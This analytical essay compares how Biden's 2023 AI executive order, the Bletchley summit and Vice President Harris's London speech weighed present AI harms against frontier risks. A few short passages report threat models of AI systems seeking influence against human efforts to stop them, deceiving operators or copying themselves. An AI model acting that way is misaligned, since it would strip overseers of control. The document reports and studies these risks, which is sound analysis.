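The order's strongest provision on present harms is in Section 10, which gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance setting "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The resulting memorandum, issued in March 2024, called these uses rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

The order took the practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework. Where they applied, an agency using software to flag suspicious disability claims, for example, would have to consult the public, check the quality of its data, and test for and reduce unequal effects on different groups. It would also have to tell claimants about the software, keep monitoring it, and give those who lost human reconsideration and a remedy. The Blueprint, a 2022 white paper, had suggested these practices, and OMB could now require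 federal agencies to follow them.

Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days of the guidance and to report publicly on its compliance. Within 180 days of the guidance, OMB had to develop a way to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with it. Private vendors might then have to supply test results to win federal business.

The guidance did not apply to AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. Nobody could sue under the order, so a claimant could not go to court merely because an agency had skipped a step. Much of Section 10 was about using more AI. It discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on chatbots, and 21 of its requirements, by Stanford HAI's count, concerned hiring and keeping technical staff.

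### Why some regulators were only "encouraged"

Section 1 names fraud first among AI's dangers, but Sections 6 to 10 give no department a specific task on it. Section 8 encourages independent regulatory agencies to consider using their "full range of authorities" against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. It also encourages the Federal Communications Commission to act against unwanted calls and texts that AI makes easier to send. Section 5 gives similar encouragement to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of the government's work on consumer fraud. The order addresses disinformation most closely in Section 4, through its work on labeling AI content.

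The reason is partly constitutional. Congress set up most of these agencies as commissions whose members serve fixed terms, and gave the commissions themselves the power to make rules. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission over a difference in policy. A president who can't fire an official has little power to enforce instructions. Presidents had therefore usually left such agencies out of their orders, and Section 3(a) does so by excluding every agency on a list in federal law.

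This explanation doesn't fully cover two of the agencies that matter most for housing and credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Both are on the list, but each has a single director, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 and 2021 that a president could fire those directors at will. Biden only encouraged the two agencies to consider making lenders check their models for bias. He could probably have pressed them harder, so custom and caution seem to have mattered as well as law.

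Encouragement from the White House still has some influence, especially on agency heads who share the president's aims. But the encouragement came with no deadline, and an agency that considered the matter and did nothing would have complied. The order also didn't have to rely on independent agencies to address fraud. It could have given a task to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes fraud and takes direction from the president.

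### Comparing the two halves

Whether the order gave more of its text to present harms than to frontier models depends on what one counts. So does whether it created new compulsory duties only for frontier models, and the two claims need to be checked separately.

Stanford HAI sorted its 150 requirements by section, policy issue and responsible agency. It also classed them as "time-boxed" if they have a deadline, "ongoing" if they call for regular or continuous action, and "open-ended" if they call for an action but give no date. Counting requirements involves judgment. Chilson's count was lower, and Stanford's includes some provisions that only encourage an agency to act. Stanford's article says Section 4 has the most requirements, but its tracker lists 30 there and 36 in Section 5.

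The tracker has 6 requirements in Section 6 and 14 in Section 7. Splitting up Sections 8 and 9 in the same way gives about 20 more, which allows this comparison:

| Measure | Section 4 (safety and security) | Sections 6 to 9 (workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in the Federal Register | About 8 pages | About 8 pages |
| Number of requirements | 30 | About 40 |
| Share with a deadline | 90% | About two thirds |
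| Strongest instruction | Commerce "shall require" companies to report | Departments "shall" issue reports, plans and guidance |
| Weakest instruction | Independent agencies "encouraged" to consider mandating security guidelines | Independent agencies "encouraged" to consider using their powers |
| Who had new duties | Agencies, AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | Agencies |

If Section 4 counts as catastrophic risk and Sections 6 to 9 as present harms, the two are about equal in length, so the claim fails on that measure. Adding Section 10 puts present harms ahead by roughly five pages, but much of that section is about recruitment and wider use of AI. The division is also imprecise, because Section 4 includes work on preventing AI-made sexual images of real people, and Section 8 includes better use of radio spectrum.

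The reporting duties for developers and cluster owners, including the thresholds, take up about one page of the order's roughly 35. By this narrower measure, the order gave far more space to present harms than to frontier models.

The second half of the claim is more accurate. No provision in Sections 6 to 10 directs an agency to impose a new rule on companies that build or sell AI. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the whole order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The exceptions are all in Section 4. The main one is the reporting duties, and the others are the proposed reporting rule for cloud companies and an instruction to take steps toward making security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

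Counting only the order's new duties makes it look more lopsided toward catastrophic risk than it was. Landlords who discriminated through software and employers who did not pay workers for all their hours were already breaking laws with real penalties. A developer that trained a model capable of helping with a biological weapon had no comparable duty to tell anyone. Biden could therefore reasonably use guidance where a statute existed and a reporting rule where none did.

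Guidance and old laws protect tenants only if somebody investigates violations, and the order gave civil rights offices no extra money. It did call for other ways to increase capacity, through training, coordination and a hiring drive for technical staff.

The difference in deadlines is more troubling. Half of the requirements in Sections 6 and 9 had a deadline, as did 64% of those in Section 7, compared with 90% in Section 4. Stanford HAI reasonably suggests that this partly reflects the subject, since preventing discrimination takes continuous effort, while a report on bioweapons can be finished. But its researchers had also found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, or at least that outsiders could confirm this more often. A civil rights task without a deadline was easier to neglect and harder for people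 outside the government to complain about.

### First reactions

On November 16, 2023, seventeen days after the signing, researchers at Stanford HAI called the order "worth celebrating as a significant step forward", and added that implementation would show "whether we celebrated too soon". They worried most about staffing, because the government still lacked the broad technical expertise that many of the tasks demanded, and federal hiring rules were complicated.

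The researchers also noticed how rushed the schedule was. Of the requirements with deadlines, 94% were due within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days. Some of that work was probably already under way, which may explain the short deadlines. The researchers also suggested that the White House may have wanted to finish as much as it could before Biden's term ended, since a new president might revoke the order.

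Opposition focused on the reporting duties in Section 4.2, which bound companies. Some technologists and investors feared for open-source software, and Stanford HAI's tracker noted "pushback by companies, lobbyists, and members of Congress" when it assessed the duties in early 2024. This was largely to be expected, since a company had little reason to spend money fighting guidance it could ignore or a report someone else had to write, but Section 4.2 required it to hand over information about its most valuable product.

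## What the Bletchley summit was set up to discuss and what it declared

The British government set the agenda for the summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, which about 150 ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners attended. Officials initially planned to discuss the most capable models and two dangers those models might pose. In October, after complaints that this was too narrow, they added a discussion of harm to society.

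### Where the idea came from

The first proposal for a British summit was about the ethical use of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that a House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain host a global meeting on the subject by the end of 2019. The committee had considered superintelligent machines but judged the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing", and was more concerned about biased algorithms, privacy and the dominance of a few technology companies. In July 2022, ministers were still asking regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

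OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk with him, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June. The companies that build the most advanced models therefore had some influence on the summit from the beginning, which gave critics a reason to distrust it. But many academic scientists had signed the extinction statement in May, so the companies' influence doesn't show that the subject was a bad one.

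On September 4 the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Attendees were to reach a shared understanding of frontier risks, set up a process for international cooperation, agree on what companies should do, find areas for joint safety research, and show how safe AI could do good. The announcement gave one example of a risk, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. None of the objectives mentioned discrimination or fraud.

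### The September scope document

The UK government set out the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published on September 25 and updated until October 31. It defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI. The harm could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic, so the definition covers problems such as a landlord's faulty screening software.

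The summit would cover much less. Officials limited it mainly to frontier AI, their term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike the definition in Biden's order, this one sets no minimum number of parameters and doesn't require a model to be dangerous. It also changes as the technology advances, so GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but would not be now. A regulator would find such a definition hard to enforce, but it was good enough for a meeting that imposed no legal duties. Officials also allowed discussion of a few single-purpose systems if their capabilities were dangerous enough.

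They then chose two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using AI in a biological attack or cyberattack. The second was loss of control, which they described only vaguely, as risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

The summit's scope left out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimize these risks, but thought existing international and domestic processes could best address them. The exclusion applied even when a frontier model caused the harm, so the summit would cover a chatbot helping someone design a pathogen but not the same chatbot giving worse advice to Black users.

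### The case for dividing the work

The government's argument for this division has three premises:

1. Frontier AI creates new dangers that cross borders, and countries urgently need to discuss them together.
2. Other bodies are already working on misinformation, bias and automation.
3. A small meeting should complement that work and not duplicate it.

The third premise is reasonable, because a two-day meeting about every kind of AI harm would probably have produced little more than a list of topics.

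The guest list gives some support to the first. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research center on international affairs, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the main existing groups where wealthy democracies discussed advanced AI: the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI. The nine were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

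But the G7 was already working on advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers that autumn. An EU official told PoliticsHome that with the G7 process "we were well covered", and that they perhaps hadn't needed the British conference (*Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*).

The guest list also weakens the second premise. If Kenya and Nigeria needed a new forum for frontier risk because the old groups excluded them, then leaving bias and misinformation to those groups excluded them from that discussion too. Officials also named the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, but Ukraine is the only member among the nine countries.

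The argument also assumes, though officials didn't say so, that the other processes were good enough. The main domestic one was a March 2023 white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, said it would amount to "toothless exhortation", according to Ritchie and colleagues. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked the government to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation, which would have tested the assumption.

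Spending gives a rough idea of the government's priorities. In October 2023 it opened a competition for ideas to reduce bias in AI systems, offering up to £400,000 (UK government, *New innovation challenge launched to tackle bias in AI systems*). It eventually paid out a little over £465,000 (UK government, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025). Its frontier taskforce received £100 million, more than 200 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because testing large models requires expensive computers, the taskforce's original brief included promoting British AI, and regulators also spend part of their ordinary budgets on discrimination. Even so, a government that relies on other processes to handle bias needs to fund them, and half a million pounds pays for little work.

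The division of labor was therefore a good reason to hold a narrow meeting, but it gave much less assurance that others were dealing with the issues the meeting left out.

### How the agenda widened in October

In the weeks before the summit, officials and their partners held two dozen events for businesses, academics and charities. The UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reports that participants broadly agreed that the risks of frontier AI deserved attention, but also raised deepfakes, financial crime, biased decisions and lost jobs. They pointed out that some of these dangers come from using AI in already harmful practices and are not specific to frontier AI.

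The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences and an official partner, was more direct. It held a roundtable with the government on October 12, and its report, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), warns that "primarily spotlighting speculative, long-term risks" might make the public doubt that anyone was attending to present ones. This objection to the agenda was practical as well as moral, because the government wanted the summit to increase public trust in AI.

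The UK government released the summit's program, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on October 16. It listed eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The first three risk roundtables covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth, on integrating frontier AI into society, included election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The September document had assigned most of these harms to other forums.

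Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches how AI affects society, saw the change as a response to feedback. He told PoliticsHome that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government had since added risks such as misinformation on a scale that could affect democracy.

The extension was small. The UK government's late-October press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, still focused on misuse and loss of control, with the discussion of society as an addition. Officials had widened the range of harms to be discussed but still limited the discussion to frontier AI. The new roundtable's title referred to *frontier* AI in society, which left out the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs and the face-matching tools behind wrongful arrests.

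### Sunak's speech

On October 26, six days before the summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he listed the dangers roughly from the concrete to the speculative. AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. Terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then read out the extinction statement.

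He then tried to reassure people that extinction was not something to lose sleep over "right now", and said some experts thought it would never happen. He did not estimate how likely it was, but said the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the risk was unlikely.

He proposed studying the risks. He announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test new models, and said he would propose an international panel of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because the government couldn't write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

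These positions are hard to combine because the new institute could not require companies to give it access to their models and would depend on their goodwill. Sunak's point about understanding is also much weaker for present harms, since Parliament did not need to understand superintelligence to legislate on software that rejects job applicants.

Sunak mentioned bias once in the speech, when describing the range of risks the institute would explore. He also mentioned the government's crackdown on benefit fraud while listing what AI could do for public services. Software that flagged suspicious claims would have been an obvious candidate for mandatory safeguards under the American order.

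### The discussion paper

Along with the speech, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a long review of the evidence. Outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI hype. Officials stressed that the review was not government policy. *Frontier AI* grouped the risks under three headings, with societal harms first, followed by misuse and loss of control.

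The section on bias says that developers can't make a model fair simply by deleting race and sex from its training data, because the model can infer them from names, addresses and other details. The paper also describes discrimination as "a kind of alignment problem". Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and is usually associated with loss of control. A hiring model that marks down women is also doing something its developers did not intend, so by this account discrimination and loss of control are related problems.

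On biological weapons, the paper said that frontier models could already give some help with laboratory work, but that no study had properly compared this help with what a person could find through an ordinary web search. It predicted that models would make cyberattacks faster and larger, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

They described two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, an AI system might actively work to gain influence. It would need both a tendency to do this and enough ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. They found early signs of some relevant abilities, such as manipulating people, but nothing in the models of 2023 that posed a significant risk.

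The other way to lose control is gradual and begins with present harms. Organizations adopt flawed systems because they are cheap or still better than the alternative, then come to depend on them, and removing them gets more expensive every year. The writers' examples of flawed systems already in use included recommendation software that promotes extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. If they were right, a hospital that can't easily switch off a biased algorithm is a small case of the same problem, and the September document had split that problem in two. There is still an enormous gap between one dependent hospital and a society that cannot recover control, and the writers called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

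### The Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

On the first day of the summit, the governments present agreed on a joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It has ten paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Subject | What the signatories affirmed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's opportunities | AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible |
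| 2 | AI already in use in housing, jobs, health and justice | Development should be safe, and the benefits should reach everyone |
| 3 | Risks in daily life, including bias, privacy and deceptive content | These issues are critically important and urgent |
| 4 | Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control | Understanding these risks is "especially urgent" |
| 5 | International cooperation | To intensify cooperation on frontier risks, and to weigh the benefits of AI when regulating |
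| 6 | Who should take part | A broad range of partners, with help for developing countries |
| 7 | Developers of frontier AI | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing |
| 8 | The forward agenda | To identify frontier risks and build policies to deal with them |
| 9 | Research | To support an international network on frontier AI safety |
| 10 | Next steps | To continue the dialogue and meet again in 2024 |

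The declaration covers present harms first, in strong language, and then frontier risks. In the third paragraph the signatories listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters needing attention. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

The word "catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration, in the fourth paragraph, where the signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models amplifying risks such as disinformation. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear.

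The signatories affirmed the urgency of *addressing* present harms in one paragraph, while in the other they found it especially urgent to deepen their *understanding* of frontier risks and of possible responses. Read literally, the Declaration calls more strongly for action on bias than on bioweapons.

The later paragraphs reverse this. In the fifth, the signatories promised to work on AI's "broad range of risks" through existing forums, which is the British division of labor again, but to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. The eighth paragraph sets out the forward agenda and is explicitly about frontier AI. In it, the signatories called for a shared scientific understanding of the risks, more openness from developers, better ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing, and more expertise in government. The research network in the ninth paragraph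 is also for frontier safety. The declaration sets up no program, group or deadline for the harms in the third paragraph.

People most concerned about extinction had reason to be disappointed too. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk from that October, defined an "adequate" summit as one where all attendees would acknowledge that continued frontier development could drive humanity extinct, and would agree in principle on rapid measures to limit the growth of AI models. The Declaration contains neither the acknowledgment nor the agreement.

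### Who agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
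- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States

New Zealand joined in October 2024.

China's agreement was the main diplomatic achievement. Some Conservative members of Parliament had opposed the invitation, and Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, told PoliticsHome that China was "a malign actor". Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Ritchie and colleagues call the result the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

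China's presence may also have affected what people discussed. CSIS noticed that discussion of cyberattacks at Bletchley was about criminals and other non-state groups, while officials in Washington worried a great deal about the Chinese government. An argument between rivals would have spoiled the summit, but every government in the room could condemn misuse by terrorists without accusing another.

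### What the roundtables concluded

The British government published short summaries of the first day's discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after going over the summaries with the chairs. The summaries don't show who said what or how many people agreed, so they are weak evidence of any consensus.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. The participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the danger would grow as models improved and spread. The next group, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expected more surprises from new models. It was particularly worried about openly published models, because nobody can withdraw one once it proves dangerous.

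Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. According to its summary, current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the physical world. (This was a fair description of 2023 models, but newer ones are much better at long tasks.) "Current models do not present an existential risk", the summary states, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control. But there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

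This position is defensible, but it does not settle what to do, because hardly any evidence could have ruled out a threat from systems that didn't exist yet. The group thought stronger measures might be suitable in the near term, including "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford University, chaired the fourth roundtable, on society. Its summary used the word "existential" in another sense, describing the risks that existing frontier models posed to society as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

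In the third summary, "existential" refers to the survival of humanity, while in the fourth it refers to the survival of institutions and rights. A country can lose its democracy and later recover it, so most of what the fourth group described is not existential risk in the strict sense. The fourth summary also gives no evidence for its claim, which is a very strong one. But the claim reflects a real disagreement over whose losses count as existential, and Vice President Harris made a similar argument in London on the same day.

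The fourth roundtable's remedies were more ordinary than its language. It proposed that governments clarify how existing laws on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and use their own purchasing to set standards. It also wanted tests of models to measure effects on society and to continue after release. These ideas resembled the civil rights half of Biden's order, and a government could have started on most of them without an international agreement.

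### The chair's summary

On November 2 the British government published its account of the whole event, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the summit's clearest statement of equal treatment, the summary reports that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that dealing with frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing ones.

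A government can address both current harms and catastrophic risks, but whether it does depends on its money, staff and attention. The summary contains no plan for dividing these between the two. For current harms, it mostly refers readers to other forums, such as the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations and the G7.

The summary is also milder than the roundtables it draws on. The fourth group had concluded that known models "are an existential threat" to democracy and rights. In the chair's version, participants had suggested that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat". The chair's list of eight more ambitious matters for later summits omits the possible pause from the third roundtable. It does include turning voluntary promises into law, making developers prove that some models are safe before releasing them, election interference, and a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

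Election interference came up again on the second day, when ministers discussed deepfakes and disinformation at a roundtable chaired by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. The roundtable's summary, published in the second set of notes titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes these risks as "already materialising" and calls for rapid action with industry before the many elections of 2024. Although the summit focused on frontier AI, ministers found at least one present harm too urgent to leave entirely to other forums.

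### What governments and companies committed to

The first of the summit's three practical results was a plan for testing models. Ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies took part in the session that produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not take part. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

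Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" in his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and said that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. In the agreement's looser wording, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing and recognize a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. The companies' firmest promise is in the chair's summary, where they agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Neither document requires a company to hand over a model by a certain date or withhold it if it tests badly.

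The testing plan covered some present harms, since its tests were meant to address societal risks as well as national security and safety. But the participants did not define societal risks, and the plan applied only to frontier models.

The second result was a scientific report led by Bengio, which all the countries at the summit supported, including China. Its writers would summarize existing research on advanced AI without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for so many governments to agree. They released the first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), six months later at the next summit, in Seoul.

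Britain's AI Safety Institute was the most substantial of the three because it had staff and money from the start. The UK government created it by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

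The institute's first evaluations would cover four areas:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for example in biology or hacking
- effects on society, including biased outputs, loss of privacy, manipulation and systemic discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards and security hold up
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

The institute's plans gave present harms a firmer place than the Declaration's forward agenda did. Ministers expected existing harms to increase as AI spread, and wanted the institute to look for them both before and after AI systems were released. They also planned research on social effects that are hard to measure. But the institute would focus on advanced AI, so a simple program for scoring welfare claims would still fall to regulators.

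The institute could not force anyone to fix the problems it found. Ministers wrote that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would have no responsibility for decisions about release. Its access to models depended on promises from the companies. Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, thought this was far too little. He said Sunak had told the public about risks "which could end our way of life" and then refused to hurry. Kyle wanted binding requirements for the companies that build powerful AI.

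## Vice President Harris's speech on what counts as existential

On November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke for 15 minutes at the US Embassy in London, about 50 miles away. She argued for a much broader idea of AI safety than the one in the summit's agenda, which officials had built around frontier AI. She represented the United States at the summit the next day.

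### What Harris said

Harris began with the dangers that most concerned her hosts. She warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives (*Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She accepted the usual name for these dangers, "existential threats", called them profound, and said they "demand global action". Applying the term to weapons that might kill millions was already a loose use of it. She did not mention loss of control, one of the summit's two main subjects.

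She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm got him kicked off his health plan. She asked similar questions about a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last question suggested that it was existential for democracy when people around the world could no longer tell fact from fiction.

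Harris drew on these cases to define AI safety, which she said must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) records that Politico's headline on the speech was "Existential to who?", but Harris did not say those words in London. The phrase appears in a White House background note that a reporter forwarded to other journalists about half an hour before she spoke. According to the note, in Bilbassy-Charters's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, Harris "has often asked: existential to whom?" The headline is therefore a fair paraphrase, and she had probably used the phrase elsewhere.

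### The real cases closest to her examples

Harris named no victims, but of the people she described, the father most closely matches a known case. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours, after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a blurry video of a shoplifter. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 after another false match. Neither man was imprisoned after a conviction, though Harris's phrase "wrongfully imprisoned" might suggest that.

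The health plan example is harder to match to a real case. Becker's *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*, a trade press report, treated it as a warning about insurers. Two weeks after the speech, the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had relied on a flawed algorithm to stop paying for nursing-home care that the patients' doctors thought necessary. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions. Even if the families were right, the patients lost payment for that care, not their insurance.

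In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into explicit images and using them to harass or extort the people shown. Harris described the same threat, though the FBI's warning was not specifically about abusive partners. An example of disinformation came from Slovakia, where a fake recording spread two days before the September 2023 election. In it, the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. A single fake is also a much smaller problem than a public that can't tell fact from fiction.

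The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) objected that people were "already pretty rotten" at all of this, and that insurers, liars and police had never needed AI to do harm. The Williams case partly supports the objection. Detectives asked a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video to pick him out of a set of photographs. But they would have had no reason to show her his photograph without the software's match. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases more easily than a careless official can.

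### The argument in premises

Harris's argument is roughly this:

1. AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, so they demand action.
2. AI already in use does harm that can ruin a person's life or weaken a democracy.
3. The seriousness of a threat depends partly on whom it harms and what it does to them, as well as on how many people it could kill.
4. Present harms therefore demand action too.
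5. AI is not truly safe until governments manage all these dangers, so "AI safety" should cover all of them.

Harris did not state the third premise in the speech, but she came close to stating it the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she says that people should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm".

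Harris uses "existential" in two senses. For bioweapons, it means that humanity might not survive, and for the man who loses his health plan, it means that his own life might fall apart or end early. If Harris had argued that existential threats demand global action and that his loss does too because it is existential, the argument would have been fallacious, because the word changes meaning between the two premises.

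Her wording partly avoids this. She said that present harms "feel" existential and demand "our action", whereas she had asked for "global action" on catastrophic risks. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the word "existential", since jailing an innocent man is a good reason to act whatever it is called. The word suggests that the two kinds of harm weigh about the same, and Harris gave no argument for that.

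Specialists also use "existential" broadly. They could call a permanent world dictatorship an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, criticizes the term because it need not relate to existence. But even this wider sense requires a permanent loss for humanity as a whole, so it does not cover a canceled health plan.

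A better defense of Harris is that she was asking who gets to define safety. The background note lists questions of this kind, including whose biases go into the code, who suffers most and "Who has been at the table?" After the summit she told reporters that civil society groups had an important voice in "defining safety, defining risk, and defining who is vulnerable". Definitions matter here because British officials had left bias off the original agenda when they chose its scope. Ministers and technology executives are also unlikely to be arrested because of a facial recognition error, so they may underestimate how much such errors matter.

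This is a good reason to invite more people, but it doesn't establish which risk is worse. In the case of extinction, the answer to "Existential to whom?" is everyone, including the jailed father and his family.

### What a full spectrum means with limited staff

A safety institute with twenty testers might have to choose between spending six months finding out whether a new model helps people make pathogens and spending that time checking the software that several states use to cut off benefits. Both jobs fall within the full spectrum of risks Harris described, and her definition gives no reason to do one before the other.

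To choose, the institute's director would have to estimate how many people each danger threatens, how badly, and how likely the harm is. The director would also need to know how much the testing would help and whether anyone else could do it. The pathogen tests have the stronger case on that last point, because people who lose benefits can usually appeal, while in 2023 few people outside the companies could examine an unreleased model. But testing the benefits software might help more, since a state can correct faulty software quickly, and the institute might find a dangerous model and have no power to stop its release.

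Harris did not offer a way to make this choice. The "false choice" she rejected in the speech was between protecting the public and advancing innovation, not between two kinds of protection. At a New York Times conference on November 29, she repeated the "full spectrum" phrase and said that government needed "the resources and the skillset" to deal with AI, according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2023), but she did not say how to divide those resources.

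Under this definition, a safety budget still has to cover both ends of the spectrum, and officials have a reason to prefer measures that help at both, such as ways of telling real recordings from fake ones.

### What the White House announced that day

Harris brought a list of new measures with her. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) describes seven, which mostly concern present harms:

| Announcement | What it involved | Concern it mainly served |
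|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and guidance on discrimination, privacy and labeling | Both |
| Draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI | Impact assessments, public notice and ways to appeal | Present harms |
| More than $200 million from ten foundations | Work on democracy and rights, workers, transparency, public-interest innovation and international rules | Mostly present harms |
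| Endorsements of a declaration on military AI by 30 countries | Legal review, training, testing and safeguards | Military use, which could involve either |
| Online contest for software developers | Tools to detect and block scam calls, especially those with AI-generated voices | Present harms |
| Call for international content standards | Ways to trace official recordings and AI-made ones | Mostly present harms |
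| Planned pledge with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition | Respect for rights when governments build, buy or use AI | Present harms |

None of the seven initiatives was only about catastrophic risk, but the administration was more interested in the subject than the list alone suggests. Two days earlier, Biden had ordered frontier developers to report their test results, a requirement Harris mentioned in the speech.

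The draft rules were the most important measure on present harms because they could bind federal agencies once final. The contest partly filled the gap on fraud in Biden's order, but it was a small response, and the fact sheet gives no budget for it.

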